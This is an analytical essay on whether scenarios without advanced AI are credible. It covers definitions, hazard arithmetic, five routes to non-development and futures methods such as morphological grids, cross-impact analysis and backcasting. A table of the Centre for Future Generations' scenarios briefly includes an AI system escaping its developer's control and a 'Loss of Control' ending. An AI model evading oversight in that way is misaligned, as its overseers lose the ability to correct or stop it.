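# Can credible scenarios be constructed in which advanced AI is never developed?

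## What it would mean for advanced AI never to be developed

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, including scientific research. As of December 2026, nobody has clearly built such a system, but a handful of large companies are racing to, and most people who write about the long-term future assume that someone will succeed. In a non-development scenario, no one ever builds one. The cause could be a physical obstacle, a treaty, a war or a loss of interest.

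The assumption that advanced AI will arrive is easy to miss because it is often built into the wording of a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The survey told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and to think about "feasibility, not adoption", which excluded war, collapse and refusal. The analysis then excluded any remaining chance of "never" by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's answers, since a gamma curve always approaches 100% over time. If a respondent privately gave a one-in-five chance to "never", that chance would be counted as a very late arrival. These choices are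 reasonable in a survey about timing, but they make 2047 a forecast of when advanced AI would arrive if nothing stopped it.

It is unclear how much the conditions matter. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a similar question, about the automation of all occupations, without the no-disruption instruction, and the even-odds date moved to 2116. They say that expected disruption or ordinary framing effects might explain the gap, but that they do not know the cause.

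Other writers state the condition more openly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and then call for such a slowdown. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* lists developments that could change the strategic picture for AI safety "by the time advanced AGI arrives", a phrase that takes its arrival for granted.

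If nobody can give a coherent account of a world that never develops advanced AI, then halting development can only delay the technology, and the useful debate is about how to use the extra time. If such accounts exist and withstand scrutiny, whether to build advanced AI at all becomes a real question.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but definitions vary widely. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult" and measures them with tests adapted from human psychology, on a scale where 100% means AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, partly on the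 ground that human cognition is not general, and favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools that "human level" has no well-defined reference point.

These objections are fair, but they matter less here than they would for a theory of intelligence. A world without computers is easy to tell from one in which machines do all the science. Intermediate cases are harder, and a behavioural test helps with them. Lifland and colleagues define a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human team in the world with no AI. Their further threshold is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Advanced AI falls slightly below that second threshold, since it only has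 to match human professionals.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in almost every field. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks recent evidence strongly supports the claim that AI will soon automate AI research. He thinks it only moderately supports the claim that AI will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. "No superintelligence" is therefore a weaker claim than "no advanced AI", and a scenario without superintelligence could still include advanced AI.

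A scenario is a coherent account of how a future could come about, offered for exploration and not as a forecast. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios for policymakers, including some in which capability stops growing. Such scenarios are used to test policies against a range of futures, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. Avin (2024) gives a reason to prefer them to expert prediction, which is that experts' forecasts tend to be poor and their disagreements can paralyse an audience. A scenario is plausible if evidence and reasoning give enough support to the claim that it could occur, though it may still be unlikely.

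A pause is a deliberate halt to frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models. It can last for a set period or until developers meet certain conditions. An indefinite pause has no planned end. A plateau is a lasting halt in capability growth without any ban.

### Where any scenario has to start

As of December 2026, AI can do things that most researchers had not expected for decades. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he found together with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking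 programs the next day. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey had estimated a 50% chance that AI would solve a problem of that rank within 27 years. Also on November 20, the testing organisation METR published its latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task leading models can finish, measured by the time a human would need, now doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached about a working week. Models are still weaker at tasks that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring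 philosophical arguments.

How close this is to advanced AI is disputed. METR has also estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its earlier pace. Lifland and colleagues took this estimate as the biggest single reason to shorten their forecasts. They report a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The public cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On the other side, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares projections from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths are 33 times those OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times Google's.

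Either way, a scenario that begins now has to include something that stops AI development already well under way. That obstacle, decision or disaster has to come after a system can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but before one can take over research as a whole, and on the shorter forecasts it has to come soon.

### Capability, duration and territory

The claim that advanced AI is never developed is incomplete unless it specifies which capability is absent, for how long, and where. It then means that no system with capability C exists at any time during period T anywhere in region R. Lowering C makes the claim stronger, because a world without even modest AI is harder to sustain than one without superintelligence. Lengthening T or widening R also makes it stronger. In the full version, C is advanced AI, T is the rest of the history of human civilisation, and R is everywhere that civilisation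 reaches. If a country bans advanced AI while its neighbour builds it, the claim is true within that country, but the full version is false.

A scenario without advanced AI becomes less likely the longer it has to last. The annual hazard is the chance that someone builds advanced AI in a given year if no one has before. A steady hazard of 1% leaves a 37% chance of still having no advanced AI after a century, but only about a 0.004% chance after a thousand years. For that chance to be 50% after a thousand years, the hazard would have to be about 0.07%. If civilisation continues without limit, any constant hazard above zero reduces the chance of never developing advanced AI to zero. To keep that chance above zero, the hazard has to shrink quickly enough that the yearly figures add up to a finite total. A scenario for "never" therefore has to explain why the technology becomes less likely over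 time, which is much harder than explaining why it fails to appear this century.

Non-development differs from delay in that the cause preventing advanced AI persists. A ten-year pause followed by a careful launch is a delay, and so is a plateau that lasts two generations and ends when somebody finds a better method. People living through a delay may have no way to tell it from non-development, because advanced AI is absent in both cases. A scenario of non-development therefore has to explain what prevents advanced AI and why that cause would persist, as well as describing its absence in 2100.

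Building advanced AI and then giving it up is also different from never developing it. The clearest example is the "Gatekeeper" scenario in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), which summarizes twelve futures by the physicist Max Tegmark. In this scenario, people create a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent any other superintelligence while interfering as little as possible, and technological progress then stalls for good. Daily life there, with slightly subhuman robots everywhere, might resemble life in a world that had refused the technology, but it depends on a superintelligence that people have already built.

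### Hard cases

A world full of powerful narrow AI would still count as one in which advanced AI is never developed. Machines might design drugs, fly aircraft and check proofs, each within a bounded task and under human direction. "Tool AI" is the usual name for systems that are useful without combining high generality, autonomy and intelligence. But if a thousand specialised programs, with another program to divide the work among them, can together run a research institute without people, the combination is advanced AI even though no part of it is. The capability variable therefore has to apply to whole systems, because otherwise a ban on "general" models would satisfy the definition while changing very little.

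If AGI arrives after 1,000 years, it has been delayed rather than never developed. For many purposes this distinction is pedantic, because a thousand years without advanced AI would settle nearly every question that anyone alive has reason to ask about it. Still, it is more accurate to state such a scenario with its date, as "no advanced AI before 3026". Many claims that people phrase as "never" are probably of this kind.

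Suppose that one laboratory builds an advanced system, tests it once and secretly locks it away. This scenario does not count as non-development, because the system has been built even though nobody uses it. The practical reason for defining non-development this way is that building a system produces a method that can spread. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. A laboratory that could build an advanced system within a year but always declines, by contrast, has not developed it. Grace and colleagues told their survey respondents to treat a task as feasible in just that situation, and to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to go ahead. Their survey would therefore count advanced AI as having arrived even in a world where every laboratory had declined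 to build it.

Human extinction next year would fully satisfy the definition, because no one would be left to develop advanced AI. Extinction belongs in the classification, and it is probably among the easier non-development futures to describe. But the argument should not rest mainly on it, because someone who asks whether humanity could live without advanced AI is asking about a world with people in it. If a probability for "never" comes mostly from extinction, the report should state that.

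The last case depends on whether the reader thinks AGI already exists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, "by reasonable standards", artificial systems now exist "that are generally intelligent". For anyone who agrees, a world without AGI is a counterfactual about how history might have gone, rather than a possible future.

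There are reasons to doubt that AGI has already arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the well-educated-adult standard, which requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and finds that the systems tested in 2025 fail it because they had severe gaps, notably in storing long-term memories. That evidence is a year old, and the field moves quickly. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues, makes a more durable point: human-level intelligence consists of many loosely related abilities, so AI may have reached it in one sense and not in another. Even if AGI has arrived, whether machines will ever take over virtually all intellectual work remains an open question. Advanced AI is a higher bar than the one Chen and colleagues have in mind, and METR's results on judgment suggest that public models have not cleared it.

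### Five routes to a world without advanced AI

The reasons nobody might build advanced AI fall into five groups: it may be impossible, it may be possible but too hard, people may stop wanting it, they may forbid it, or a collapse may leave them unable to build it. Two existing collections of future scenarios help provide examples for these groups.

Bussmann's *60+ Possible Futures*, a list posted on the forum LessWrong, contains 22 futures without AGI. Bussmann calls it a brainstorm and offers to add any suggestion that Bussmann gives at least a 0.01% chance of happening. The other collection, *Possible Futures*, is a decision tree that the blogger Fernando Borretti published in November 2026. Two of its branches end before the question of superintelligence comes up: "Misuse Doom", in which AI destroys the world by following someone's orders, and "Butlerian Jihad", a ban named after the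 crusade against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. Two more follow if progress fizzles out. In "Enduring Complementarity", AI stays uneven and goes on assisting human workers, while in "Permanent Underclass" it takes almost all their jobs without ever becoming superintelligent.

| Route | What stands in the way | Futures in *60+ Possible Futures* | Nearest ending in Borretti |
|---|---|---|---|
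| Impossible | No machine could do it, even in principle | Theoretical Impossibility | Enduring Complementarity |
| Too hard | Human ingenuity or resources run out | Lack of Intelligence; Lack of Resources | Enduring Complementarity |
| No longer wanted | People lose the motive | Stagnation; Unnecessity | None |
| Forbidden | Law, cost, shared norms or force stop the builders | Successful Treaty; Surveillance; Regulation; Humanity Grows Up; Catastrophic Risk Tax; Once-but-never-again AI; Terrorists; three kinds of "pivotal act" | Butlerian Jihad |
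| Collapse | Nobody is left who can build it | Destruction by humanity, by nature or by aliens; Distraction; Forgotten Knowledge | Misuse Doom |

Two of Bussmann's futures fit nowhere in the table. In one, a run of bizarre coincidences keeps foiling the builders, and in the other, aliens melt every computer. The table also omits "Permanent Underclass" from Borretti's tree, which divides futures by whether they include superintelligence. That future has no superintelligence, but machines do almost every job, so it has very likely crossed the lower threshold of advanced AI.

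Bussmann's ten futures under "forbidden" include a treaty that caps computing power and a surveillance state that records every keystroke. Another is a "pivotal act", a single action by a small group or a narrow AI that makes AGI permanently impossible to build. "Regulation" is perhaps the least dramatic future, where governments act against discrimination and job losses, AI research stops being profitable, and AGI never appears, although hardly anyone set out to prevent it. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes deliberate prevention, since it places full AGI "outside the Gates". There are probably so many entries about prohibition because writers can think of many ways to stop people, so the number of entries is little evidence of how likely any of them is. Similarly, in three of Tegmark's twelve futures, people never build superintelligence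 because of a surveillance state, a return to pre-technological life or self-destruction, rather than because the technology fails to work.

The routes also differ in how much continued effort they need. If advanced AI is impossible, nobody has to do anything to prevent it, whereas people would have to keep enforcing a ban. A commenter on Bussmann's list doubts that they could, arguing that as hardware and algorithms improve, someone will eventually be able to build AGI on little more than a gaming laptop, and then no treaty can stop everyone. Even if a ban couldn't hold everywhere forever, a treaty might still work for decades, while the necessary hardware is large and expensive.

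Collapse can be temporary too. In Bussmann's "Distraction", a nuclear war or an economic breakdown makes AI research unfeasible, but this only delays AI unless the disruption lasts or keeps recurring. "Forgotten Knowledge" goes further, with survivors who rebuild but never rediscover the idea of a computer.

Some of the more convincing futures combine two routes. In "Once-but-never-again AI", a powerful system short of superintelligence causes a catastrophe, which leads the survivors to switch it off and permanently ban AI development. Whether this counts as non-development depends on how capable the system was. If it already matched people at research, the scenario would belong with "Gatekeeper", among those in which advanced AI is developed before further development stops. Borretti also allows for an international agreement to fail, returning the world to the start of the tree.

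## How futures researchers would build such a scenario

"People forbid it" is one route to a world without advanced AI. To turn it into a scenario, someone has to describe that world, connect it to December 2026 through a series of events, and check that its parts fit together. Futures researchers, who help governments and companies plan under uncertainty, have standard methods for doing this. None of these methods reliably predicts the future of AI, according to Avin (2024) in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*. But using them requires scenario writers to state what a world without advanced AI would need.

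### Two axes, four worlds

The best-known method builds scenarios around two uncertainties. It grew out of work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which ran its first scenario exercise in 1967. Wack (1985), who had led Shell's scenario team, argued that planners should treat uncertainty as a permanent feature of the business environment and reason with it. The four-box diagram that most people now associate with Shell is part of the method used by Global Business Network, a consultancy that two former Shell employees co-founded.

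*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from GO-Science, the British government's science office, explains how to build scenarios. A group starts with at least ten factors that are both important and highly uncertain, and rewrites each as a line between two opposite outcomes. It then picks two independent lines and crosses them to form four boxes. For each box, the group describes work, politics and daily life, chooses a neutral name and writes a short narrative.

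For advanced AI, one axis could run from "known methods are enough" to "no human method is enough", and the other from "states permit it" to "states forbid it". Advanced AI gets built in only one of the four boxes. In the second, states forbid a technology that could have been built. In the third, states permit it, but developers try and fail. In the fourth, states enforce a ban on something nobody could have built, and never find out that it was impossible.

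A diagram with only two axes leaves out collapse and loss of interest. The axes may not be independent either, since governments are more likely to ban a technology that looks close. The diagram also doesn't show how long any of its worlds would last. FoAM, an arts and futures group, warns that the technique tends to produce "exaggerated versions of the present", which is a serious problem for a scenario that has to hold for centuries.

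The choice of axes can also serve the interests of whoever makes it. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, argues that the company used scenarios to promote images of an oil market without limits while oil-producing countries and environmentalists were stressing that oil was finite. An AI company and a campaign for a ban would probably choose different axes. The quality of the research behind the axes also matters. Napier Collyns, one of the consultancy's founders, told *strategy+business* that Shell's insights came from "years of deep research", and the magazine adds that the method has since shrunk to workshops of three or four days.

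### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis handles more than two uncertainties. The researcher lists the main factors, gives each a few possible values, and treats every combination of values as a candidate world. The researcher then checks the values in pairs and discards every world containing two that could not occur together.

The grid below is only an illustration.

| Factor | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
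|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Within reach of known methods | Needs new ideas that take decades | Beyond human ability |
| State policy | States race | Light regulation | Enforced worldwide ban |
| Demand | Buyers want full automation | Buyers want tools only | Buyers reject AI |
| Supply of AI chips | Growing | Flat | Shrinking |
| Social stability | Stable | Repeated crises | Collapse |

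Five factors with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. There are ten pairs of factors and nine pairs of values within each, so the researcher has to make 90 judgements. Suppose that five pairs fail:

- An enforced worldwide ban cannot coexist with collapse, because nobody is left to enforce it.
- A growing chip supply cannot coexist with collapse.
- A flat chip supply cannot coexist with collapse either, since chip factories depend on a worldwide supply chain.
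- States cannot race while buyers reject AI, because the racing states are themselves buyers.
- The chip supply cannot keep growing if buyers reject AI.

Those five exclusions remove 96 combinations and leave 147. One of the remaining combinations has the need for new ideas, an enforced ban, demand for tools only, a flat chip supply and a stable society. A scenario based on it might read as follows.

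*In 2027, AI systems write most software and prove difficult theorems, but they remain poor at choosing which research questions to pursue, and several expensive attempts to train that skill fail. Governments use the lull to ban the training of systems that do research on their own, and they send inspectors to the few factories that make advanced chips. Companies resist less than expected, because hospitals, banks and engineering firms are happily buying tools for bounded jobs. Chipmakers stop adding capacity. By 2060 no crisis has been bad enough to send the inspectors home, and the scientists who might have found the missing ideas have spent their careers on other problems.*

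The grid supplied the elements of this story, but the writer had to work out the order of events and their causes. Nothing in the grid rules out somebody finding the missing ideas in 2070, so it could easily describe a long delay rather than a permanent absence of advanced AI. Checking values in pairs can also miss a conflict that appears only when three are combined.

The share of surviving worlds without advanced AI depends entirely on how the values were divided up, so it shouldn't be read as a probability. If any one of four values (beyond human ability, an enforced ban, rejection by buyers, or collapse) is enough to prevent advanced AI, then 99 of the 147 surviving worlds, or about two-thirds, never have it. Splitting "states race" into three kinds of race would lower that share.

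### A full-scale example

The most relevant published use of this method is a July 2025 study of advanced AI by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Its team began with 25 factors, although the published tables list only 22. They selected factors by how much a change in each would alter major decisions about policy, investment and research, then cut the list to nine by dropping those they judged to be mainly causes or consequences of the others. The team framed each of the nine as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, so there are 512 possible combinations of answers.

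The team ruled out some pairs and triples of answers, then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories. For example, they ruled out a US–China arms race without automated AI research because they thought AI would not become urgent enough for national security. They did not assign likelihoods.

The team reports that 20 outside experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts, and the appendix names 18 of them. The team deliberately excluded people with direct industry ties. The group included Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-moving *AI 2027* scenario, and Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development. A panel with more historians of failed technologies, or more arms-control negotiators, might have pressed harder on how development could stop.

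The final set has five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | Premise | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI settles into useful but narrow applications | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate with capable AI agents | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | An AI system escapes its developer's control, and states cooperate | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
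| Arms Race | The US and China treat AI as a military asset | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Take-off | AI rapidly improves itself | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

One of the study's main conclusions is that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". The Centre for Future Generations bases this on the AI that already existed in 2025, whose wider adoption could by itself change work and cultural institutions. The conclusion is therefore compatible with advanced AI never arriving. But a scenario in which AI stops advancing in December 2026 cannot describe a world like that of 2019, because it has to include the effects of adopting the AI that already exists.

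None of the ten endings describes a world permanently without advanced AI, probably mainly because of their short time frame. The Plateau stories end in 2029 and Licensed Utopia ends in late 2032, which is too soon to tell whether advanced AI will never be developed or is only delayed.

The choice of factors also mattered, because the team set aside the causes that a non-development scenario would most naturally use. These "upstream" factors included a public backlash, a shortage of training data, limits on chip supply, a global economic crisis and a Chinese move against Taiwan that cuts off chips. Several of them appear in the stories, but none was among the nine factors that generated the combinations. The team defined the backlash as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely, and noted that this would make an end to scaling more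 likely.

An international agreement was among the final nine, defined broadly enough to include a complete ban above some threshold, but the stories make little use of that possibility. Even in the ending that Özcan and colleagues call Unstable Pause, American and Chinese companies keep developing stronger models internally while their governments restrict public release. By mid-2031 the American president has approved a twelve-month "controlled pilot" of AI research agents, and Beijing copies it within days.

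Finally, the team removed some combinations because they were less useful to policymakers, including at least one it considered plausible. It may have left out a scenario in which advanced AI is never developed because that seemed less urgent, so the scenario's absence is weak evidence against its plausibility.

Part of the study is also out of date. In its Plateau scenario, progress has levelled off by late 2026, whereas METR's measurements from November show it speeding up. A plateau is still possible, but it would have to start later and at a much higher level.

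### Cross-impact balance analysis

A morphological grid records whether two conditions can coexist. Cross-impact balance analysis also records whether they support each other, which makes it the most useful of these methods for a scenario that has to last. GO-Science suggests a simple step toward this, scoring each pair in the grid from −2 to +2. The full method scores the influence in each direction separately, because a ban may affect chip supply differently from how chip supply affects a ban.

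Experts judge how strongly each value of one factor promotes or hinders each value of another, often on a scale from −3 to +3. With the five factors above, they need 180 scores, twice as many as before. The analyst then takes one complete scenario and adds up its influences on each possible value of each factor. The scenario is self-consistent if, for every factor, the value it includes scores at least as high as the alternatives, meaning that the rest of the scenario supports that value.

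The invented scores below apply the test to state policy in the scenario written up earlier.

| Influence on state policy | States race | Light regulation | Enforced ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI needs decades of new ideas | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Buyers want tools only | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Chip supply is flat | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Society is stable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−3** | **+1** | **+2** |

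The ban has the highest total, so it holds. Suppose a researcher then finds the missing ideas, and advanced AI comes within reach of known methods. If the first row changes to +3, 0 and −3, the totals become +1, 0 and −1, and the scenario changes to a race. On these scores, the ban lasts only while advanced AI remains hard to develop. To make the ban permanent, an author would have to add something that keeps it in place after a breakthrough, such as inspections that work even when the forbidden method is cheap.

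The arithmetic can make the result look more objective than it is, because every score is somebody's opinion. Self-consistency also doesn't guarantee permanence. The method can show that nothing inside the model would change a world, but a discovery or a war from outside the model still could.

### Backcasting

To backcast, a group fixes a future state and works back to the present, asking at each step what must have happened just before. In GO-Science's version, participants then mark each critical event as wholly, partly or not at all within their control, and turn the result into an action plan. GO-Science intends the method for preferred futures, but the backward reasoning works equally well for a future that nobody wants.

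Researchers could start with a stable world in 2126, where a ban on advanced AI has held for a century, and work backward. Inspectors in that world must be able to detect a forbidden project that uses the hardware and algorithms of 2126, so governments must have tightened the rules repeatedly as AI became cheaper to train. Before that, the ban must have survived the first time a major power saw an advantage in leaving it. Earlier still, somebody must have found a way to verify compliance, and states must have agreed to use it. If the shortest current forecasts for advanced AI are right, states would have to reach that agreement within about a year.

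GO-Science also describes a quick exercise in which one group builds a timeline forward from the present while another works back from the chosen future, without looking at each other's work. For this question, the exercise would be useful for showing where the two timelines conflict. If the forward timeline has states racing in 2028 and the backward one requires a treaty by then, the scenario has to explain why the states change course.

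Backcasting cannot show that a path is likely. The participants assume that the end state occurs, so they nearly always find a way to reach it. A path that needs five events, each with a 70% chance given the earlier ones, has only about a 17% chance of happening.

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how the exercise affects participants. It describes a one-day workshop that the research organization RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on June 12, 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, executive-branch staff and two former members of Congress. Most already had some connection to one of the organizers.

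Two groups each received a scenario of human flourishing in 2045. The participants imagined that they had written a bestseller explaining how the world got there, and a professional journalist interviewed a spokesperson from each group about the book. Over lunch, the participants heard three historical case studies about monopolies, investment booms and busts, and machines that replaced workers. Then they revised their accounts.

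In the morning, the groups mostly criticized the scenarios and sketched familiar paths. In the afternoon, they discussed broader changes, including whether institutions built in the twentieth century would need reworking. Lempert and colleagues think the history helped cause this shift. That is plausible, but the workshop had no formal evaluation or comparison group, and people may well think more broadly on a second attempt at the same task. The organizers recommend surveying participants before and after future workshops and comparing groups that receive the history with groups that do not.

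One of the two scenarios, "Rising Choir", also depicts a world without AGI. Robots do more than 95% of daily tasks, the world economy has grown twentyfold, and AI has not become AGI because of "both regulatory and developmental limits". The scenario doesn't explain these limits further. Participants questioned the economic growth and the AI voting tool at the center of the story, but the proceedings don't record anyone asking how the limits had held for two decades. Backcasting from a world without advanced AI would need to make that question the main task, since participants can otherwise take the absence of AGI for granted and spend the day on something else.

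### Counterfactual history

Counterfactual history applies similar reasoning to the past. A historian changes one event, keeps everything else as close to the record as possible, and traces the consequences. If AI still develops in much the same way, the event was probably less important than it seemed. This can help identify which causes a scenario without advanced AI would have to remove.

Manheim's *Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* removes the early AI safety movement from history. Nobody prominent warns about AGI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Investment starts more slowly. Language models appear as a dull feature of cloud computing, and businesses use them for procurement and customer service. Researchers take years longer to discover how much models improve with scale, but by then they have far better hardware. By 2027 the technology has largely caught up with real-world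 forecasts but has few safeguards, and the story ends with superhuman systems that people barely control.

Manheim says that none of this is evidence. The story assumes that the technology "remained just as possible" and that companies would follow the same incentives, so it comes close to assuming that AGI eventually arrives. It also makes a second change by having the Dutch company ASML license its chipmaking technology to other firms during the pandemic. That makes chips more plentiful and contributes to the rapid ending, so the story does not isolate the effect of removing the safety movement.

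When Manheim removes people and companies from history, others take their place. This suggests that a history in which AGI never arrives would have to remove something with no ready substitute, such as the fact that larger models work better.

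## What makes a scenario credible

Futures methods can easily produce scenarios without advanced AI. The illustrative grid above left 99 of them, and most would not be worth studying. Picking out the few that are requires a standard that doesn't simply favor the best-told story. Everyday language doesn't help much, because people use "possible", "plausible" and "probable" loosely and often reject a claim that nobody made.

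### Five different properties

In the weakest sense, a scenario is possible if each event in it could happen on its own. Governments could station inspectors in every advanced chip factory, and every government could collapse. But a scenario in which inspectors keep enforcing a worldwide ban after every government has collapsed is internally inconsistent, because nobody is left to pay the inspectors.

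Consistency is fairly easy to achieve. *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility* describes a study in which participants were trained in a standard scenario-writing technique and then wrote about what might happen in the six months after Turkey's government barred Syrian refugees from entering. Their scenarios were significantly more likely to score well on coherence than on the other criteria, which included plausibility and completeness.

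A scenario can be consistent without being plausible. In one future on Bussmann's list, bizarre coincidences stop every attempt to build AGI. That story doesn't contradict itself, but no evidence suggests that the coincidences would continue.

A plausible scenario can still be improbable. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster in 2029, the major powers respond with a treaty that caps computing power, and their successors keep renewing it. Governments have answered disasters with strict rules before, and few factories make advanced chips, so each step has some support. Someone could accept all of this and still give the whole sequence a 2% chance.

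A scenario can be probable without being desirable, but no complete non-development scenario is clearly probable as of December 2026, so any example has to be conditional. If a nuclear war destroyed the chip factories and most of the states that depend on them, the world would probably still have no advanced AI ten years later, but hardly anyone would want to avoid advanced AI that way. Desirability affects probability only because people work toward futures they want. Otherwise, wanting a treaty to last is no reason to expect that it will.

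### What "plausible" means

Plausibility is the hardest of the five properties to define. Urueña (2019) notes in *Understanding "Plausibility"* that researchers treat it as a necessary test of a scenario but have not agreed on what it means or how to apply it.

*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek et al., 2013) defines a scenario as plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". The paper develops this definition into a set of indications that a scenario's users can look for, and illustrates them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. For a world without advanced AI, relevant evidence might include a technology that states have already agreed to forgo, or an inspection method that works on a small scale. Readers can use such evidence to examine a scenario piece by piece without assigning a probability to the whole. It is hard to decide how much evidence is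 enough, though, and evidence that a treaty could last a thousand years is much harder to find than evidence that it could last ten.

Schools of scenario planning have long disagreed about whether to judge scenarios by plausibility or probability. A planner can use both, by first asking whether the evidence supports each scenario at all and then assigning rough odds to the ones it supports. This only works if people can distinguish plausibility from probability, and there is some evidence that they don't.

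*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment, run during the coronavirus pandemic, on how the wording of instructions affects the extreme values people give. One group of participants considered further waves of the virus in the United Kingdom, and another considered the British housing market. Participants saw diagrams of causes leading to an outcome, such as the number of deaths, and gave a high and a low value for it. Depending on the condition, the instructions asked for extreme values that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". The "probable" and "plausible" values did not differ significantly, while the "surprising" values were more extreme, and making the diagrams more complex had no effect.

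The tasks had little to do with the permanent absence of a technology, so the result may not fully apply here. But it suggests that when people call non-development implausible, they may only mean that it is unlikely. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that judgments of plausibility, like judgments of probability, depend on past experience. By that standard advanced AI looks implausible too, since no machine has ever taken over all of science. Workshop organizers would probably get a wider range of non-development scenarios by asking for surprising ones first and checking the evidence afterward.

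Urueña distinguishes between planners using plausibility to rule out scenarios and using it to enable discussion of a future that people would otherwise ignore. Urueña calls this approach relational, which suggests that a scenario's plausibility depends partly on who is judging it, what they know and what they need it for.

Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* shows how a group can decide in practice whether a scenario is credible. Around 2008, researchers at Arizona State University wrote ten short descriptions of future nanotechnology products and took them to scientists and engineers with relevant expertise. If a scientist objected that nobody was doing such work, the facilitator asked whether the device would work if a particular technical hurdle were overcome. The scientists also listed the discoveries each product would need, with estimated dates, and the team searched 4,700 publications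 for related research.

One product that failed this review was a tattoo made with magnetic ink, which the wearer could rearrange using small electromagnets. An engineer used equations for particles in a magnetic field to explain that the magnets would pull the ink out of the skin instead of moving it sideways. The engineer then realized that the same effect could make a tattoo removable, and the group accepted that version as plausible.

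Writers of non-development scenarios could likewise ask experts to check their work. A chip engineer could tell them whether inspectors could find every factory that matters, and an arms inspector could tell them how people would cheat. Political claims are harder to check, because no equation predicts how long a treaty will last. Selin's group asked the scientists about technical plausibility and left economic and political plausibility to a public website. The choice of experts also matters, and most of the scientists in the later workshops already knew the center or had worked on science policy.

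CLICCS, a climate research program at the University of Hamburg, has tried to make social judgments of this kind more systematic. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, researchers identify the social forces that drive a given future, the conditions that help or hinder those forces, and how both have been changing. They aim to find futures that are, in the words of the program's 2023 report, "not merely possible but also plausible". In 2021, CLICCS applied the method to whether the world would reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2050 and judged this "currently not plausible".

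The word "currently" is important. If researchers assessed a worldwide ban on advanced AI in this way, they would ask which way public opinion, the interests of AI companies and relations between the United States and China were moving. They might well reach the same verdict today and a different one after a serious accident. Selin also stresses that plausibility depends on context and can change over time. A scenario can also become less plausible, as happened to the plateau that Özcan and colleagues placed in 2026.

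Ordinary readers also rely on other cues. In *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (2020), Schmidt-Scheele drew hypotheses about those cues from philosophy of science, psychology, narrative theory and linguistics, and tested the main ones in a quantitative and qualitative experiment. The resulting map of plausibility indicators also covers how assessments vary between scenario methods. In the article *'Plausible' energy scenarios?!* (2020), Schmidt-Scheele proposes that the judgments of people who had no part in writing a scenario depend on how well the story is told and structured, how far they trust its sources and methods, and their own worldview and style of thinking.

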